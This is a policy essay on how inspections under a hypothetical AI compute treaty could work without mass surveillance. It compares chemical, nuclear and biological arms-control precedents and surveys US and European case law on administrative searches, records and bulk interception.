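The OPCW acknowledges that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, though inspectors practice for one. The right to request one may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. Syria is the clearest case in which a state should have used that right.

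Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, and the OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that all of it had been destroyed. The OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete. It documented numerous chemical attacks after Syria joined and attributed some of them to the Syrian armed forces.

Still, no member state demanded a challenge inspection of Syria, which had Russia's backing. The OPCW's director-general explained in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that his staff cannot start an investigation when someone makes a credible allegation of chemical weapons use, and that only member states can take decisive action. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an Uppsala University study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, explains that states do not use challenge inspections against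 a violator backed by a great power.

The inspectors got proper access only after President Assad fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) reports that they have since visited 20 locations, interviewed weapons experts and collected about 6,000 documents, and that the new authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages. At least two of the locations may be sites that Syria should have declared. In March 2026, further visits were on hold because of fighting in the region, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

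This record suggests that inspectors could miss serious violations of an AI treaty, but it is moderately reassuring about surveillance. The OPCW suspected for eleven years that Syria had a hidden program, yet it neither sought nor gained the power to monitor Syrians. This is some evidence that inspectors who cannot find everything won't inevitably keep expanding their search. It is weaker evidence about governments that believe a single hidden training run could kill everyone, since they would have much more reason to keep searching.

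The OPCW's voting rule at least favors inspection, because an inspection goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it. The MIRI draft would instead give the United States and China a veto. If states hesitated to accuse Syria, they will hesitate more to accuse either of these two countries.

### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the Americans asked for seven. According to an account in War on the Rocks, no technical expert had produced either number. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, since every visit would offer reassurance but also a chance to spy.

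A simple calculation shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections a year might have mattered. Suppose seismographs recorded 70 doubtful tremors a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose which tremors to visit at random. Three visits would have about a 4% chance of catching the test, and seven would have a 10% chance. Over ten years with one secret test each year, the chances of catching at least one would rise to 35% and 65%. Real inspectors would do better, because they would start with the most suspicious tremors. But inspectors would have to visit all 70 to be certain of detecting a test, and the calculation doesn't determine what chance of detection is high enough.

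The talks on a full nuclear test ban failed. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain instead signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the United States and the Soviet Union could detect without entering each other's territory. The treaty did not ban underground tests, and those two countries went on to carry out more than a thousand of them.

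Governments that had to choose between more intrusive inspections and more doubt about compliance narrowed the treaty instead. An AI treaty could similarly restrict only very large training runs.

Later instruments removed much of the original difficulty of detecting nuclear tests. The comprehensive test ban of 1996, which is still not in force, has a worldwide monitoring network of 337 facilities. A nuclear explosion sends waves through the ground that stations can detect thousands of kilometers away. A small training run produces no such signal, so better sensors alone may not settle a similar argument about AI.

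Biological weapons are a more discouraging precedent, because the convention that bans them still has no standing system of inspections. An article in War on the Rocks cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why biotechnology is hard to police. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls also contributed to the failure of negotiations on inspections. The article places AI somewhere between biotechnology and missile silos, because a large cluster is easy to see but may serve permitted research, commercial products and the military at the same time.

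### Controls that reach ordinary people

The IAEA and the OPCW deal with governments and, through them, with the owners of facilities. Neither monitors the public. They most affect employees, whose records inspectors read and whom they may question. DESNZ's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, which covers how the British government carries out the chemical convention, lists declarations, inspections and licensing as the main activities.

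But national laws on some of the same hazards do apply to ordinary people. A 2006 federal law requires anyone who buys cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine in an American pharmacy to show photo identification and sign a logbook, because the drug can be used to make methamphetamine. The seller must keep the entry for at least two years. Many states also connect pharmacies to a shared database that blocks a sale if the buyer has exceeded the legal purchase limit.

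The European Union has similar rules on chemicals that can be used to make explosives. Since 2021 a private person has needed a license to buy hydrogen peroxide stronger than 12%, and some countries do not issue licenses. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases to the authorities within 24 hours.

The pharmacy logbook fits the definition of mass surveillance because it collects information on every buyer, and nearly all of them are buying the medicine to treat a cold. The surveillance is narrow, limited to one product and a few facts about each sale. Governments adopted both sets of rules because people were making drugs and bombs at home from goods on open sale, which factory inspectors could do nothing about. Neither set grew out of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

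The number of people a rule reaches also seems to depend on where its limit is set. The European rules leave weak hydrogen peroxide on open sale, so people can bleach their hair without a license. An AI rule that exempted all consumer hardware would likewise let people buy it without a license. If dangerous training became possible on a few graphics cards, however, the obvious precedent would be a register of everyone who buys a graphics card.

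Nuclear controls have also affected the public, though less often. After September 11, 2001, the United States installed radiation detectors at ports and border crossings, where patients with medical isotopes in their bodies sometimes set them off. The detectors scan nearly everyone and everything that passes, but they measure only radiation, so they usually record nothing about an innocent traveler beyond a false alarm.

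A secret program of the same years was much worse. In 2005 US News & World Report revealed that federal officials had been measuring radiation around more than a hundred Muslim sites in the Washington area, including mosques, homes and businesses, without warrants. No inspection treaty required this. The officials feared a terrorist bomb, and their portable instruments let them search without going in. This case should worry defenders of an AI treaty more than the IAEA's record, because it shows that a frightened government may conduct warrantless surveillance even when an inspection regime stays within its limits.

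### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Uppsala study draws on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Its figures suggest that a treaty between the United States and China would not look much like the IAEA. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Multilateral treaties used an international body's inspectors in 47% of cases. Every clause that protected spying by satellite and other national means appeared in a two-party treaty.

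A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned medium-range missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans did not need to know much about what went on inside. Inspectors could watch a chip factory or a data center in the same way to make sure no chips left unrecorded. But inspectors at the gate would not see a finished AI model leave, because it can be sent through a network cable or carried out in someone's pocket.

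Nuclear work leaves traces that are hard to remove, so inspectors can often reconstruct a violation afterward. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop that its owners had renovated before letting them take samples. By contrast, the operator of a computing cluster can finish a forbidden training run, delete the logs and return the cluster to ordinary work, leaving it looking exactly like its neighbors. Data-center inspectors therefore need tamper-evident records that begin before the violation.

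Chips also have mostly lawful uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast them with sarin, a nerve agent that has no civilian use. They write that the question for AI is whether a capability is dangerous, rather than whether a substance is present. The contrast is slightly overstated, because the chemical convention also covers substances that industry makes in large quantities, and its inspectors manage to check those. They can do so partly because converting a plant to weapons usually requires different equipment or leaves odd entries in the records, whereas a cluster can switch from a medical model to one that writes cyberweapons without any new equipment.

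AI inspections may also expose more damaging secrets than nuclear inspections do. Andrew Coe and Vaynman argue, in work cited by War on the Rocks, that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can also reveal the other's weaknesses. Most of what an inspector sees at a nuclear power station is of little use to a rival. At a frontier laboratory, the code might be the most valuable thing in the building, and an inspector could memorize an important idea from it.

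The article's main concern is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Better AI analysis would help inspectors find violations, but it would also let them infer more secrets from the same data and help violators hide. Politicians who dislike the treaty could then point to the remaining doubt and demand more access. An inspection regime could plausibly grow this way, although the Soviet Union refused such demands in 1963.

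The Uppsala researchers add two practical problems. First, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Second, the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Inspectors do not need to be leading engineers to count chips and check seals, but they probably do to judge whether a training method is new or a model is dangerous. The speed problem is harder to avoid, because officials who must keep revising the rules can widen them each time.

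Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organization, modeled partly on the OPCW and partly on the test-ban monitoring network. As a first layer, it would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, and draw on data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites if something looked wrong or a state asked, and would make routine visits to the most important ones. An unusual pattern of computing could trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another.

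Automatic triggers are a sensible answer to the OPCW's experience in Syria. How intrusive they would be depends on the data they use. A trigger based on missing chips or the power use of a very large building would rarely involve anyone but the owner of the chips or building. A trigger based on patterns of cloud use would rely on data about customers, which raises the same problem as searching internet traffic for hidden training runs.

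## How courts separate inspecting a business from watching the public

Whether inspectors may enter a data center or see its customer records would also depend on national courts. Most of the relevant rulings come from the United States and apply the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant to search a home for evidence, and a judge may issue one only on probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect that the search will find something. A treaty would not change these limits. In Reid v. Covert (1957), four Supreme Court justices wrote that no international agreement can free the government from the Constitution, and later majorities of the Court have agreed.

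### Warrants that need no suspicion

Building inspectors rarely have probable cause in that sense, because they visit every building of a certain type. In 1967 the Court heard the cases of a San Francisco tenant who had turned away a housing inspector and a Seattle man who had refused to let the fire department inspect his locked warehouse. In Camara v. Municipal Court and See v. City of Seattle, the justices held that inspectors need a warrant if the occupant refuses, but they made this "administrative warrant" easy to get. The city only has to show that it chooses buildings by reasonable standards, such as their age or the time since the last visit.

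In 1978, the Supreme Court applied the same rule to federal workplace-safety inspectors in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.*, after the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm kept one out. The inspectors had to show only that the visit met reasonable standards set by Congress or the agency, not that conditions at the firm broke the law.

An ordinary treaty visit fits this rule well. A judge could approve it if shown that the site is on a list of all clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and is due for its quarterly chip count. The rulings therefore give little support to the claim, made in the 2023 debate, that chip controls by themselves breach the Fourth Amendment.

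### Closely regulated businesses

Some businesses get less protection from warrantless inspections. In United States v. Biswell (1972), the Supreme Court upheld one at a pawnshop with a federal license to sell sporting guns. The Court reasoned that a dealer who accepts such a license knows that officials will check his stock and records.

The conditions for this exception come from the Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five plainclothes officers had entered a Brooklyn junkyard, copied down the identification numbers of cars and parts, and found that some were stolen. The record did not show why they had picked that yard. Six of the nine justices approved the search. They held that inspectors of a "closely regulated" business can do without a warrant if:

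- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business;
- the regulation would not work without warrantless inspections;
- the law itself does the job of a warrant, by telling owners what inspections to expect and by limiting their time, place and scope.

Much of a chip inspector's work would be checking identification numbers against a register. The Court also allowed the owner to be prosecuted for the stolen goods, although the inspection was officially about his license and records. This supports one of the critics' worries, since evidence from a treaty inspection could presumably be used for unrelated charges unless Congress forbade it. New York's highest court later rejected the exception under the state's own constitution.

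The Supreme Court read the exception narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, keep the record for 90 days, and show it to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail. Five justices struck down the requirement to show records on demand because owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they faced punishment.

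This puts little burden on the police. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, and somebody reviews it only if the owner objects. For a surprise visit, officers can get a warrant without telling the owner. The majority also left in place the duty to keep the register, which nobody had challenged.

A cloud company's customer list is much like a hotel register. Under Patel, the company could contest an inspector's demand for the list, but the ruling gives the customers no hearing of their own. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with the government could hand over the list without objecting.

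### Would data centers qualify?

The Supreme Court counted only four closely regulated industries in Patel: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. The majority reasoned that hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous" and that criminals can misuse almost any business, not just hotels. Little concluded in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that the Court appeared to be restricting its earlier doctrine.

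Today's data centers are more like hotels than mines, because most of the work in them is harmless and the danger depends on what a particular tenant does. A law enforcing a treaty also could not easily bring them under the exception for closely regulated industries just by ordering inspections. Los Angeles did not argue that its own ordinance made hotels closely regulated, and the majority called that wise.

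A reasonable counterargument relies on Donovan v. Dewey (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld warrantless inspections of stone quarries. Quarries had no long tradition of regulation, but the Court put more weight on how pervasive and regular the regulation was. The justices noted that requiring a long history of regulation would exempt new industries such as nuclear power from these inspections, however dangerous they were. A law that required licenses, chip registers and scheduled visits for every very large cluster would resemble the mine-safety rules the Court upheld.

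Lower courts have reached different results since *Patel*. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit upheld the warrantless inspection of a massage business. Another federal appeals court, in a challenge to a Kansas kennel law summarized by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, refused to assume that the exception applied, partly because the industry lacked a long tradition of regulation.

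Ordinary data centers would probably fail the test, but sites licensed for frontier training under a detailed statute might pass it. Even if a site failed, treaty inspectors would lose little, because they could still enter with an administrative warrant.

Permanent monitoring is a harder legal question than entry because the inspections in these cases were visits, whereas cameras and network taps would run all year. Congress could require operators to accept this equipment as a condition of their licenses, but the judges in the kennel case also revived a claim that a state cannot make a license depend on giving up Fourth Amendment rights.

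Monitoring software on chips raises a related problem. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) cites the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help open a dead attacker's iPhone. The agency then paid someone else to break into the phone, so no court settled whether the government could force a company to cooperate in this way. The paper proposes letting chip software collect a limited set of facts, such as whether a run has passed a threshold or snapshots of a model's weights, but not the training data. Reporting that a run has passed a threshold reveals very little. The weights, however, may be the most valuable thing a company owns, so a company would have good reason to fight their collection in court.

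### International inspectors on American soil

Congress had to fit foreign inspectors into these rules when the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The resulting 1998 law is in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. Officials must first ask the owner's consent, which the owner can refuse for any reason or none. What happens next depends on the type of inspection:

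| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| If the owner refuses | Administrative warrant | Criminal search warrant |
| What officials must show a judge | The plant has to report under the convention, and inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure | Probable cause to believe that someone is breaking or has broken the law |
| Yearly limits in the warrant rules | Two visits to most plants; 20 nationwide for the lower-risk types | None |

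Under the agreed procedure, officials choose which lower-risk plants to inspect by a weighted random draw, which keeps them from using inspections to harass a particular company. To single out a site on suspicion, they need much better evidence.

An AI treaty could copy most of this, though a limit of 20 visits would be too low for monthly chip counts. The challenge rule would also make it hard to meet the MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline for opening a suspected site. American officials would need the owner's consent or a judge's approval within a day, and a secret report from Chinese intelligence might not convince a judge.

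The U.S. Code also limits what inspectors may look at and who may come with them. They cannot examine financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it. Samples may not leave the country for analysis. Staff of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not join the visit, which keeps those agencies from using it to look for other violations. But the law does not keep the police out, since an FBI agent must accompany nearly every team.

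These limits deal with other uses of the data better than anything in the treaty drafts. They work well for a chip count but would work badly for a review of training code and data, because research data is what such a review examines.

The same law lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. If China kept an equivalent power under an AI treaty, each government could keep inspectors out of the sites that the other most wanted to see.

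### Looking from outside

Officials would look for undeclared clusters with instruments that don't require entering a site. After Dow Chemical refused to let environmental inspectors back into a 2,000-acre plant in Michigan, the government hired a commercial photographer to photograph it from the air with a mapping camera. In Dow Chemical Co. v. United States (1986), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was not a search and so required no warrant.

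The majority added that equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology, might be a different matter. That caution has less force now that anyone can buy satellite images.

In Kyllo v. United States (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon and detected heat from lamps used to grow marijuana indoors. The Court held that this was a search. The imager showed only warm patches on a roof and wall, but the Court refused to distinguish between intimate and trivial details of a home. It distinguished Dow, which concerned an industrial site. The government could therefore probably take infrared images of a suspected data center without a warrant, but it would need one to sweep residential streets with the same camera.

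A federal appeals court has applied a similar rule to household electricity data. Naperville, Illinois, gave its residents new electricity meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes. In Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville (2018), the court held that the city, which ran the utility, was searching homes by collecting these readings, because they can show when people are home and which appliances they use. The judges still found the search reasonable because its purpose was to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone. They warned that they might decide differently if the readings were more frequent or easier for the police to obtain.

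For about a decade, Sacramento's public utility searched customers' meter readings to help police find marijuana growers, without any prior suspicion of the households. A California court ruled in 2025 that this violated a state privacy law. Marijuana lamps and AI chips look much alike on an electricity meter, so a search for small hidden AI clusters could easily subject households to the same kind of surveillance.

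### Records that companies hold

Officials can often learn more from a company's records than from a camera. Under a rule from the 1970s, people lose their Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied the rule to bank records and dialed phone numbers. It would probably also cover a dealer's record of who bought AI chips, so the police could get that record with a subpoena.

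The Court has since refused to extend this rule to people's movements. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also a search until June 2026, when it ruled in the case of a man who had robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019.

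Police had no suspect in a credit union robbery, so they got a warrant ordering Google to find phones that had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users. The officers narrowed these to nine, asked for two hours of their movements, and then obtained three names, including Okello Chatrie's. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that obtaining even two hours of such data is a search. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, so it did not ban the technique.

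In its ruling, the Supreme Court compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user reasonably regards as his own even if they are stored on Google's servers. Conversations with a chatbot seem at least as private. If judges agree, a network tap that let treaty officials read them would be a search of the users, and the data center's consent would not by itself make it legal. A tap that reported only the amount of traffic between chips would be much easier to defend.

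The ruling also cites a 1984 case, United States v. Karo, in which the Court treated monitoring a hidden radio beeper as a search because it showed whether an object was inside a home. A chip kept at home would reveal the same thing if it reported its exact address, but the location check in the Chip Security Act is much too coarse to do so.

### European rules on bulk interception

The MIRI draft leaves open whose communications states may intercept. For the 46 members of the Council of Europe, the European Court of Human Rights has filled part of that gap. Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom (2021) concerned British agencies that collected internet traffic in bulk and searched it with "selectors", such as an email address. The judges did not forbid this. They held that the intrusion grows as the agencies move from collecting messages to searching, reading and keeping them, so that safeguards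 must apply at every stage. National law has to specify:

- the grounds for bulk interception;
- the circumstances in which agencies may intercept a person's communications;
- how they obtain authorization;
- how they select, examine and use the material;
- what precautions they take when sharing it;
- how long they may keep it, and when they must destroy it;
- how an independent body supervises them;
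- how an independent body reviews their conduct afterward.

Britain lost on three points. A government minister had authorized the interception instead of someone independent, the applications did not state the categories of selectors, and analysts could use selectors linked to an identifiable person without prior internal approval.

A European agency that scanned internet traffic for signs of hidden training would have to meet all these conditions. It would have to meet them even if it recorded only volumes and destinations, because the Court applied broadly the same safeguards to data about communications as to their content. Before sharing material, a state must also make sure that the recipient has safeguards against abuse, which is hard to reconcile with the unfiltered sharing in the MIRI draft.

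The European court protects businesses too. In Société Colas Est v. France (2002), it ruled against France because competition inspectors had raided companies and seized thousands of documents without a judge's approval.

### A campus, a university and a house

If the United States joined a treaty that limited clusters to 16 H100s, how would these rules apply to three places that exceeded the limit?

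Officials could find a commercial campus with 100,000 chips in satellite images and the grid operator's records without conducting a search. The owner would probably consent to inspection. If the owner refused, an administrative warrant based on a published schedule would be enough. Inspectors could count chips, read serial numbers and check seals. They would need separate authority to read customers' files, most likely a warrant naming the customer and the suspected violation. Defenders of inspection have this kind of site in mind, and American law already treats such a visit as an inspection.

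A private university's cluster of 32 chips, housed in four servers drawing about 22 kilowatts, would not show up from the air, so officials would probably learn of it from the seller. If the university had declared the cluster, inspectors could visit it under an administrative warrant. If it had not, whether they could still use that kind of warrant would depend largely on how Congress wrote the law. The chemical law allows routine warrants for any plant that is required to report, which seems to include one that failed to. But if inspectors came because of a tip, a judge might treat the visit as a criminal search and ask for probable cause, which a delivery record for the four servers would do much to establish.

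The usage logs would include the names of students and researchers, who could claim protection for their stored files much as Google users can for their documents. A ban on the research itself would raise a separate issue under the First Amendment. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a law professor sued because he wanted to post encryption programs online, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech.

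**A private house with unusual power use.** Seventeen H100s running constantly would use about 8,700 kilowatt-hours a month, not counting cooling, which is nearly ten times as much as an average American home uses. Officials who already suspected the resident could probably get the monthly bills. In 2012, a federal appeals court enforced a drug agency's subpoena to an Alaskan electricity cooperative for the consumption records of three homes. Officials would need a warrant to use a thermal camera or enter the house.

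High electricity use alone should not be enough for a search warrant. Suppose one American home in 10,000 used that much electricity for a lawful reason, such as a workshop or cryptocurrency mining. That would be about 13,000 of the country's 130 million homes. If 20 others hid illegal clusters, more than 99% of the homes searched on the basis of electricity use alone would be innocent. Officials would also have to go through everyone's bills to find these homes. A record of a chip purchase would narrow the search to one address without anyone looking at the neighbors' data, which is a strong civil-liberties argument for tracking chips from the factory.

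### How far courts can be relied on

These protections stop at national borders. Chinese courts cannot strike down national legislation, and the European court binds neither China nor the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court held in United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990) that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. American agencies looking for hidden training runs abroad would therefore face few constitutional limits on collecting information about foreigners.

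A lawful measure can also be mass surveillance. The European judges allowed bulk collection of messages if the safeguards are adequate, and the judges in the Naperville case allowed a city to record every household's electricity use. Defenders of a treaty measure therefore cannot show that it is narrow just by arguing that it would survive in court.

Courts are also slow. Google received its first warrant of the kind used against Chatrie in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Supreme Court did not rule until 2026, and Chatrie may still not benefit, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. Google's users got protection in July 2025, almost a year before the ruling, when the company finished moving their location data from its servers to their phones. Google says it can no longer answer such warrants.
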